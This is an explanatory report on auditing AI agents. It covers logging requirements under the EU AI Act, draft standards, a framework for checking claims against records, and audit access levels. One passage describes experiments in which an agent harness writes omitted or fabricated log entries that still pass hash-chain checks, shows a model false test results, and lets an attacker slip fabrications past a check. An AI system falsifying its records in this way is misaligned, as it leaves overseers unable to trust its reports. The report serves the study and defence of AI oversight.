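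This evidence is indirect. The scanner didn't measure ACR or any of the other metrics, and a separate gateway could accurately record a call to a badly written tool. The projects also include Generative Agents, a simulation of characters in a small town, and MLAgentBench, a research benchmark, so they aren't a good sample of what a hospital would buy. The figure of 617 also isn't a count of confirmed defects. When the researchers scanned another platform, OpenClaw, with a later version of the tool, it automatically classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives. Most of those arose because OpenClaw is deliberately designed to trust its plugins, so the same rate may not apply to the six projects.

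The delay measurements are more convincing. Aegis is a containment layer that can also hold a call for a person to review. It signs its records and links them by hashes. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so few users would notice the delay. The figures don't include the time a clinician takes to review a held call, which may be hours.

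Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. By the rule of three, blocking all 48 is consistent with missing up to about 6% of similar attacks. If a refill took ten calls and the errors were independent, about 11% of harmless refills would trigger at least one false alarm. The records identified the program that made each call but not the full chain of agents behind it.

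The third set of experiments tested a way to trace text to agents after the logs are gone. The researchers used secret keys to make each agent leave a faint statistical pattern in its choice of words. An auditor with the keys could then estimate which agent had written each part of a text. With four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, its score for identifying agents fell to 21.5–24.5%, compared with 0–4.2% for other methods. Scores this low are too weak as evidence to blame an agent for a harmful refill.

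The method also has to be set up in advance, because the agents must leave the pattern while they write. It identifies who wrote a text but doesn't reveal whether a draft met the twelve-month rule or whether someone had altered the record. The researchers accept that it can't replace good logging.

They also acknowledge that they examined only open-source projects and haven't carried out a complete audit, which would measure all five dimensions on one deployed system and end with a verdict. The work provides fairly good evidence that checking and recording each action adds little overhead. It is still unknown how many commercial agents keep adequate records.

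### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must capture events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

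The article is specific only about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, these systems must log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, Zhao points out, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. A bank's loan system could therefore record thousands of events and satisfy the general wording while leaving out the field an auditor needs.

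The duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that lawmakers fixed these dates, so they apply whether or not the technical standards are ready.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes two forthcoming logging standards. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and maps the requirements to the Act.

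The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that VDE summarised in December 2025 covers context well. It calls for logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, and for details of failures, such as retries, fallbacks and escalation to a person. The table of contents in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, also lists a section on detecting anomalies in the logging component itself, which could help when an agent keeps working after its log has stopped.

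The draft prescribes no fixed set of fields. This is sensible for a standard that has to cover both loan systems and medical scanners, but it means two hospitals could follow the standard while only one stores the date of the patient's last visit. Each hospital still has to go through its own rules and list the fields each rule needs.

The draft of prEN 18229-1 that CEN released for comment in May 2026 ties the amount of logging to possible harm. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs long enough to identify and attribute it. In the lisinopril case, doctors might not discover an injury to the baby until birth, several months after the refill, so a system that deleted its logs after thirty days would not meet this requirement. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event. A clinician's failure to respond to a hand-over would qualify, but ordinary logs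 could easily miss it because they record what programs do.

Neither standard is ready to be used to show compliance. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final approval stage on 28 August 2026, and prEN 18229-1 was still awaiting approval in late September, according to Zhao. prEN 18229-1 is listed for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties begin. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that allows AI standards to skip the formal vote after a favourable consultation. If the logging standard takes this route, it may appear sooner, but comments from the consultation will not be addressed until the next version.

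Providers that follow a published logging standard will be presumed to comply with Article 12 only once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The first AI Act standard cited there covers quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports, so following it gives providers no presumption of compliance for logging.

### Records and patients' privacy

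A complete log of the refill agent's work would contain patients' names, drugs, test results and perhaps whole clinical notes. It would become a second medical record, which people not involved in treating the patients might read. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues list redaction, encryption, selective recording and hashes as possible remedies, but they don't establish which of these would leave a record good enough for an audit.

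A hash would let the hospital show which version of a note the agent read without copying the note into the log. The auditor would compute the hash of the note in the patient's file and compare it with the logged hash. If someone has since edited or deleted the note, the auditor can detect the change but can't recover the original. Hashes also hide short entries poorly. Anyone could compute the hashes of all 190 drugs on a list like Utah's and see which one matches, unless the hospital adds a secret value to each entry before hashing it.

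Privacy can also conflict with attribution. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 calls for user identities only where privacy permits, but without an identifier for the clinician, an auditor can't establish who signed a draft. A staff code would probably be a reasonable compromise, with the key linking codes to names held separately.

If the hospital kept only the fields that its rules require, it would protect patients' privacy fairly well and an auditor could still check compliance, but investigators would struggle to explain a failure that no rule anticipated. To learn how the agent missed the pregnancy, for example, they would need to know which notes it received, and the rules about drugs, quantities and visits don't require the hospital to record that. Keeping references to the notes, with hashes and tight limits on who may follow the references, seems worth the extra intrusion for a system that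 can cause irreversible harm.

### Well-recorded harm

Nian and colleagues' definition of auditability does not require an agent to behave well. An agent that broke every rule on every request would be auditable if the record showed each violation clearly. The lisinopril refill would also be auditable, with a verdict of "comply", but a signed, complete and accurate log of it would not have helped the patient or her baby.

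Nian and colleagues address the related objection that blocking harmful actions matters more than auditing them later. They argue that an allowed action still needs a trace and a human override still needs a record of who made it. They are right, but how much the trace helps depends on whether the harm can be reversed. If a payment agent sends money to the wrong account, the bank may be able to use the log to find the payment and reverse it. If a patient is irreversibly injured, the log can only help other patients. The hospital might search for other drafts in which the agent overlooked a note from an outside clinic, and contact those patients before they take the drug.

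Good records can also expose dangers that the written rules don't cover. If signature times show that a clinician approved forty drafts in six minutes, an auditor can question whether the clinician was really reviewing them, even though each draft complied with the policy and no rule set a minimum review time.

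## Checking one claim against the records

Organisations usually make claims about many actions at once, such as that a person approves every external email or that a clinician signs every refill, so an auditor has to judge hundreds of actions together. Zhao tests the email claim against the records of a fictional firm whose AI agent reads one folder of case documents, summarises them and emails them to people outside the firm. Zhao invented the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the reasoning but is not evidence of how well auditors would do with real logs.

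An auditor couldn't check the claim "A person approves every external email" as it stands. It doesn't specify the dates it covers, whether one approval can cover ten documents, whether clicking "yes" in a chat window counts, or which log would show a missing approval.

### Rewriting the claim

Zhao calls a claim *auditable* when someone has specified, before the check begins, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. Financial auditors already work this way. Under the international standard ISAE 3000, a practitioner considering an engagement checks whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence is obtainable. Zhao borrows this structure but leaves out sampling, auditor independence and how large an error must be to matter, so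 the verdicts aren't professional assurance opinions.

For the firm's agent, the rewritten claim looks like this:

| Part of the claim | Entry for the email agent |
|---|---|
| Original statement | "A person approves every external email." |
| Policy | P-7, version 3. Each email with an attachment sent outside the firm must fall within a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. |
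| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026. |
| Records and writers | The agent writes its own log. The authorization server logs grants. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries. |
| Decision rule | One of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. |
| Out of reach | What the approver understood or intended, and who bears legal responsibility. |

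The new claim covers less than the old one. It leaves out emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential paragraph into a message without breaking P-7. Even with an attachment, the grant covers the file and the recipient but not the text of the email. A client who had read only the original sentence would probably expect more, and it is better to learn about these limits from the worksheet than after a leak. The last row is useful for the same reason, and *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which builds on Zhao's work, also calls for an explicit statement of what a record does not establish.

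The three verdicts have exact conditions:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that an action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the breach is an absence, such as a missing grant, the log that should contain the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each action complied.
- **Undecidable:** neither condition holds. The auditor then names the record that would have settled the question.

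### Five states of the evidence

Suppose the auditor starts with only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address. The job involves only one outside lawyer, so the agent is over-privileged. But the configuration contains no emails, so the auditor can't determine from it whether the claim about March is true.

The auditor then obtains all three logs and looks up an email labelled tx-19. At 10:02:11 on 4 March, the authorization server recorded that the user Alvarez had approved a grant for this recipient and this attachment. The agent's log entry, three seconds later, refers to that grant. The gateway logged the delivery to the same recipient at 10:02:15, and the hash it computed from the attachment matches. This email therefore met P-7, but the claim about March still lacks support because the auditor has to match every other delivery in the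 same way.

Another email, tx-23, went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface, under Alvarez's account, but no grant. The gateway shows the delivery, and the server's log contains no grant that would cover it. These records contradict the March claim. Alvarez may well have wanted to send the document, but P-7 requires a grant.

That verdict depends on the server's log being complete for the whole period in which someone could have approved a grant still valid on 6 March. To show that a grant is missing, the auditor needs an unbroken log going back as long as a grant lasts, so violations are much easier to establish when grants last an hour than when they last thirty days.

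For tx-31, the agent's log again lists no grant. It also lacks the identifier that would link the email to entries in the other logs, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A person may have approved a grant in that hour, so the auditor records the verdict as undecidable rather than as a violation, and reports the lost log as a separate failing. This verdict is correct, but it gives a firm with something to hide an incentive to lose its logs. A certifier could remove that incentive by refusing a certificate whenever a required record is missing.

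In the fifth state, the signatures and hash chain in the agent's log all verify. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The log may have dropped an entry, the agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email, so it would break P-7 if the agent sent it. But the claim doesn't cover emails sent by people, so the verdict is again undecidable. The firm could prevent this by having the gateway record which program sends each message.

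The March claim is not supported in any of the five states. It is contradicted once tx-23 is included, whatever the auditor learns about the other emails. It would be undecidable without tx-23.

### Two histories that leave the same records

Zhao proves, using a simple model, that some of these limits hold however skilled the auditor is. In this model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its log but never records an action it didn't take. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records.

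A *world* is one possible history of March, including the records it left. Let *R*(*w*) be the records the auditor reads in world *w*, and let *V* be the auditor's rule, which turns records into a verdict. The rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Now take two worlds, *w*₁ and *w*₂, with the claim true in *w*₁ and false in *w*₂. The lemma states that for any sound rule,

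if *R*(*w*₁) = *R*(*w*₂), then *V*(*R*(*w*₁)) = *V*(*R*(*w*₂)) = undecidable.

The records are the same in both worlds, so the rule has to return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in *w*₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in *w*₁, so the only verdict left is "undecidable".

Suppose the agent's log lists two emails, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. An auditor who has only the agent's log can't tell which happened.

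Zhao uses the lemma to derive three conditions that the evidence must meet before an auditor can call a claim supported.

*Coverage by an independent record.* Suppose the agent could have sent one more unapproved email without changing any independent record the auditor reads. Then for every world in which the claim is true, there is another with the same records and one extra, unlogged violation, so by the lemma the records don't support the claim. The auditor therefore needs an independent record that the extra email would have changed, such as the log of a gateway that every external email must pass through. The auditor should compare the two logs in both directions. Looking up each agent entry in the gateway's log tests whether the recorded emails went out, and looking up each gateway delivery in the agent's log tests whether the agent recorded every email that did.

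*Approval bound to the action's arguments.* Suppose Alvarez approved sending a contract to the outside lawyer, but the server recorded only that he approved "send email". The approval record would be the same whether the agent sent the contract to the lawyer or to a competitor. An approval record has to include the details that determine the action's effect. The approval must also appear in a record that the agent doesn't write, because the agent's own interface could log a confirmation that nobody gave.

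Signatures and hash chains can protect the entries in a log, but they can't show that the log is complete. Protecting the entries also requires someone outside the firm to hold a *checkpoint*, a copy of the chain's latest hash. Otherwise the firm could rewrite the chain and sign it again. An email that was never logged affects neither the signatures nor the checkpoint, so both verify whether or not the email exists.

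Meeting these conditions does not guarantee that the records support the claim. For instance, if the agent can reach the internet without going through the gateway, the gateway's log doesn't cover every email, so an auditor also needs evidence of effect exclusivity.

The weakest assumption is probably that the writers are independent. In the worked case, the firm's IT department exports the gateway's log and its identity team exports the grants. That separation may be enough for an internal audit of the team that runs the agent. But a client who distrusts the whole firm should count all three logs as the audited party's own, and the lemma then applies to them together. Such a client would need a record from outside the firm, perhaps from the recipients' mail systems.

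If a hospital claims that a clinician signs every refill, an auditor could start from pharmacies' records of the refills they dispensed and look for the signature behind each one. This would catch an unsigned refill even if the hospital's own systems had left it out, but only if the patient collected the drug.

### Why one exception is enough

The tx-23 verdict needs only a few records. The gateway and the agent's own log show that the agent sent the email, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it. The agent broke P-7 in every world that fits those records, so no further evidence could overturn the verdict against the claim.

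Supporting the claim is much harder because the auditor has to rule out a violation anywhere in the month. If the agent sent 400 emails with attachments and the auditor has matched 399 of them to grants, the claim is still undecidable.

Auditors usually check a sample instead of everything, but Zhao's method doesn't cover sampling. If an auditor picked 60 of the 400 emails at random and found a grant for each, by the rule of three up to about 5% of the emails could still lack one. That is reasonable evidence that the agent nearly always gets approval, but the firm claimed that it gets approval for every email. The auditor would also have to draw the sample from the gateway's log, since a sample from the agent's log can't include an email the agent left out.

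### A signed log that is false

A supplier's signed, tamper-evident log may not be good enough in practice, because signatures can't reveal an event nobody recorded (Zhao's third condition). *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real *harness*, the software that runs an agent, carries out its tool calls and usually writes its log.

The researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and then made aider write false records while it ran. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14, it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified all 28 times because the harness computed it from whatever it had written. Many suppliers offer this kind of protection as an audit trail.

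The researchers kept a second log, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. A harness has to contact the model and act on its surroundings, so one program logged every message to and from the model, and another logged the processes that started and the files that changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's log. Events that appeared only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's log, and events that appeared only in the harness's log had been fabricated or altered. The comparison exposed all 28 false records.

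The researchers knew in advance what was false in those runs, so they also tried harder tests. They made one careful change to each of 115 logs from runs with a different model, and the comparison found 109 of the changes while reading one log at a time. The number of false alarms for these logs is unclear, because the software wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs under the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, but only one after they extended the list. They then finalized all the rules before running a third company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 changes in that test, and the check for fabrications flagged none of 84 unaltered logs.

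Reading the logs more carefully is a poor substitute. Claude Sonnet 5 detected 49% of the alterations in an earlier set of 115 logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. A panel of people did worse, detecting 37% and wrongly flagging 10%. Asked directly whether a log was faithful, the model rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply but also 5 of 13 faithful ones, so it had little ability to detect omissions.

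Logs also lose events by accident. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects them all and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, the logs for 19 of 28 runs were missing tool calls. If one of the rejected calls attempted something forbidden, a hospital auditor would find no trace of it and no sign that anything was missing. Across all the harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

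Checking claims against an outside ledger can also miss falsehoods. If a harness changes the output of a failed test to "passed" before showing it to the model, the false result enters the ledger with the rest of the conversation. Dai and colleagues tried this, and only the record of processes exposed the change, because it showed that the test program had exited with an error. An attacker who knew the comparison rules also got 35 fabrications past the original check by reusing sentences the model had written. After the researchers added a one-line fix, the attacker failed in all 50 attempts.

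Whoever runs the ledger could falsify it too. The model's supplier may keep its own copy of each exchange, and in this study the supplier's copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. A hospital could ask for such copies, but they would show only what passed between the harness and the model, not what happened in the prescribing system.

Dai and colleagues used an AI model to examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A second model also found none. The experiments used five harnesses on coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to a refill agent that works all day. The hash chain's failure should still apply, because it doesn't depend on the task.

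### What the American and internet drafts leave out

Two of Zhao's conditions depend on how systems issue and record permissions. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on this. It started from *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta that describes how to apply existing identity and permission standards to agents. An IETF working group adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version in September 2026.

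In the July text, a user who delegates a task signs in to the authorization server, usually in a web browser, and explicitly approves the access. A confirmation in the agent's own interface does not count as authorization until the agent ties it to a grant from that server. Under this rule, the click behind tx-23 would not have been enough. Kasselman and colleagues concede that asking for approval partway through a task may need further design work.

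The draft is less demanding about logs. Audit records must be tamper-evident and contain at least seven kinds of information, including the agent's identity, the tool, the action requested and the decision. The list doesn't include the action's arguments, so a log could meet the minimum by recording that the agent sent an email but not who it was sent to. The draft describes tokens bound to details such as the amount of a payment, but these control how services pass permissions to one another and don't show that a person approved the amount. It also doesn't require a second writer, and it leaves the policy and the criteria for compliance to each organisation.

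A separate IETF draft on auditing proposes using audit records generated in several places to link a user's intent, the delegation, the authorization and the action. This is closer to what Zhao's conditions require.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting templates for public documentation of AI. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) cover datasets and models but leave whole systems to future work because they consider documentation practices for systems less mature. The templates define no fields for an approval step or for the rules that limit an agent's actions, though a supplier may add fields. A buyer could therefore receive a complete description of the model inside the email agent without learning whether version 3 of P-7 was in force.

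NIST also has a project on the identity and authorization of agents. In February 2026, it asked the public how agents could keep tamper-proof, verifiable logs and how to link their actions to a person's authorization, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). By late October NIST had published ten principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten. One principle is that an agent's actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident trail that the agent cannot alter. Even a trail that met this principle could lack an email if nobody entered it.

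Zhao proposes three additions to such guidance: fields for the versions of approval steps and other controls, approvals bound to exact arguments that also appear in the minimum audit record, and a named second writer for every kind of consequential action. The last would probably help auditors most, since the other two depend on someone recording the action.

### Approving emails one at a time

P-7 lets a person approve several documents for one recipient in a single grant. Zhao argues that constant requests to approve each email separately may lead people to trust the agent's suggestions too readily, and that a grant for a defined batch is just as easy to check against the logs.

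NIST staff also warn that people who see frequent requests may approve them by reflex, which weakens accountability, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* (2026), a Japanese report on a NIST blog post. The post gives the example of a "flight plan" that a person approves in advance to limit what the agent may do.

Batch approval makes sense for the firm, because a lawyer can read five documents for one recipient together and the hashes prevent the agent from swapping a file afterwards. It makes less sense for refills, because the clinician has to check each patient's record separately. In both cases, a grant shows that someone approved the action but not that they understood it.

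Nobody has yet tested whether Zhao's method leads auditors to the right verdicts. Zhao suggests planting known violations in a complete set of records, then deleting fields or whole logs and re-signing a shortened log. The test would count correct verdicts, correct uses of "undecidable" and false reports of violations, and measure how long each check takes. Auditors might not use the method if the checks take too long. At ten minutes per email, matching the 400 sent in March would take more than 66 hours.

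## Who audits, and with what access

The auditor who found the unapproved email tx-23 had logs from three sources and no reason to overlook a violation. In practice, the audited company usually decides which records and systems the auditor may see. It often chooses and pays the auditor too, so an auditor who reports a violation may lose a client.

### Questioning a system, opening it and looking around it

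Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With *black-box* access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and read its outputs, much as a customer can. If the refill agent reveals another patient's diagnosis, the auditor has proved that it can, but finding no such disclosure is much weaker evidence that it can't.

Black-box tests also make it hard to tell which part of a system produced a result. If the refill agent doesn't draft a renewal for a controlled drug, the containment layer may have blocked the request, or the model may never have made it. A new version of the model might make the request, so the auditor needs to know whether the layer would block it.

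*White-box* access includes the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers it learned in training, and the signals inside it while it runs. It lets an auditor do at least three more things:

- **Search for failures efficiently.** The auditor can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the chance of a harmful output, and use the results to find a prompt that produces one.
- **Examine internal signals.** These might show that the model recognises a test even when it doesn't mention this, although the methods for reading such signals are still imperfect.
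- **Train the model further.** By removing the refusals that the developer trained into it, the auditor can see what the model could do if those refusals failed.

*Grey-box* access is partial, and might include the probability the model gave to each possible next word.

Even with the weights, an auditor can't see what a company does with its model. Casper and colleagues therefore called for *outside-the-box* access, meaning information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as its code, documentation, training data and internal test results. An auditor with this access might discover that staff ran ten tests and published only the best three. The weights also could not have shown that the hacking tests had an open internet connection.

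Companies reasonably worry that an auditor might leak or lose their model weights. Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could work at the company's offices, or run white-box tests through a controlled interface without downloading the model. The technology for such interfaces is still immature. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used secure areas of Nvidia chips to protect both sides' material, but the trial covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

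Brundage and colleagues also extend the access argument from single models to whole companies. They warn of *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrongly applies the finding to the whole. For example, a developer may run an internal model with wider permissions than the public one, or may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and a company may protect its public service well but its model weights poorly.

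### The access that a containment audit needs

A hospital that buys its model from a large developer is unlikely to get the weights, but an auditor can check many claims about containment without them. To check that the refill agent can draft refills only for listed drugs, the auditor needs, in effect, black-box access to the model and white-box access to the containment layer: the layer's code and running configuration, the network rules, the list of who holds which passwords, and the logs.

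The hospital can grant most of that access itself, but only the developer can supply evidence about tools that run on the developer's servers.

Claims about the quality of the agent's work depend much more on the model. An auditor can estimate how often the agent misses a pregnancy in a patient's notes by testing it on realistic records. White-box access might help explain the errors, but nobody can currently predict from the weights how often they will occur. A hospital that wants an auditor to vouch for the agent's judgement therefore needs more access for the auditor, and will still get a less certain answer.

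### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spent three weeks with a public interface and one who spent a year inside the company can both report that they found no serious problems. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to distinguish such audits. The levels apply to developers of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available.

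| Level | Typical duration | Access | What auditors check | What they assume about deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box use of several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | The company's statements are largely true |
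| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; incident reports, safety documents and staff interviews | Whether the company's own tests give the same results again, whether staff followed the release rules, and whether the audited model is the deployed one | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; continuing access to internal messages about safety | Major training runs, releases and exceptions as they happen; undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
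| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; inspections at short notice; several independently chosen audit teams | Tampered hardware, hidden systems and even fairly small secret training runs | The company may try hard to cheat, but not with methods wholly unknown to the auditors |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't count such brief work as an audit. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, well short of even the typical AAL-1 duration.

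An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch negligence or selective reporting of favourable results, but may miss sophisticated fraud. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who thought the company would take any chance to deceive its auditors. AAL-4 draws on methods for verifying arms control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues think governments might one day need it to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

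They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. One possible definition of that group is companies that had a system within three months of the state of the art at some point in the past year. They don't say which developers, if any, should have to meet the two highest levels.

In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They guessed that the methods for AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and those for AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. One obstacle is *compute accounting*, which means ruling out a large secret training run by tracking how a company uses its computing power. The field also had no generally accepted, detailed criteria for these audits, and no agreement about how much a system must change before it needs another audit.

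They estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, at least $1 million at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the higher levels, but they call these figures very uncertain. Few hospitals could pay that for a refill agent, but one audit of a developer could serve thousands of its customers.

The levels are a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that an AAL-2 audit finds the problems it is meant to find. Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that test AI systems or might sell such audits. The last column of the table is also useful for audits of organisations other than frontier developers, because an auditor of a hospital's agent also has to decide whom to believe. If the auditor trusts logs exported by the hospital's own IT department, the audit report should state that assumption.

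### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text, in which companies that train and deploy frontier models agree to four layers of control:

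1. **Internal controls** monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensure that they don't hack or access other systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

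The commitment is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Under the third layer, a company may choose an evaluation with no pass mark instead of an audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories named no common auditor or single testing method, though they agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

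Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls and then issues a favourable report on them.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers if companies had to use accredited assessors. But her description of the gap is accurate, since the quoted text requires only that the auditor or evaluator be "independent" and "external". A company could meet that requirement even if it chose the assessor, set the scope and could drop the assessor after an unwelcome report.

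### A trial with polluting factories

Economists have tested how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In Gujarat, India, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year randomised trial of a different system, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

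The trial covered 473 plants. About half kept the existing system, in which each plant picked its auditor and negotiated the fee. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Technicians revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

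Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors passed 93 of every 100 plants. If the 7 they failed really were over the limit, then 52 of those 93, more than half, should have failed too.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. They had a reason to cut pollution because the regulator could penalise them once it had accurate readings.

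The researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, so the trial is strong evidence that the new incentives caused the improvement. It can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. It also covered only one Indian state, where the old system may have been unusually corrupt.

Whether the results carry over to AI depends partly on how easily someone can check an auditor's work. Just as a second technician can measure the same chimney, a second auditor can submit a draft for an unlisted drug to the refill agent's containment layer, or match twenty random deliveries from a mail gateway with their approvals. If the first auditor falsely reported that the limits held, the second would have a good chance of finding out, which is another advantage of auditing enforceable limits. Catching an auditor who was too generous about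 the quality of the agent's medical summaries would be much harder, because two honest doctors might disagree about them.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, employers that use such software have had to get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The city was the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024).

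For that study, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether their software falls under it. An outsider can't distinguish an employer that wrongly excluded its tool from one that has no such tool. The researchers call this "null compliance". An auditor using Zhao's three verdicts would have to call most of these cases undecidable.

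Auditors report an *impact ratio*, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is often a warning sign in American discrimination cases, and nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. We can't tell from the published reports whether the tools were fair or whether employers with poor results decided that the law didn't apply to them.

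Later reviews were harsher. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied the law through auditors' experience and could find only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. It concluded that the law had failed to create a sound market for audits that improved fairness in hiring. One reason was that the law required employers to publish audit results but not to stop using a biased tool.

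New York's State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and found it ineffective. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) advises employers to expect stricter enforcement, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

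Gujarat's factories were audited, but many of the reports were false. In New York, very few audits were published and a bad result had no automatic consequence, though there is little sign that the published audits were false. Randomly assigning auditors would have done little for New York until more employers were required to have an audit.

### How independent AI evaluators are

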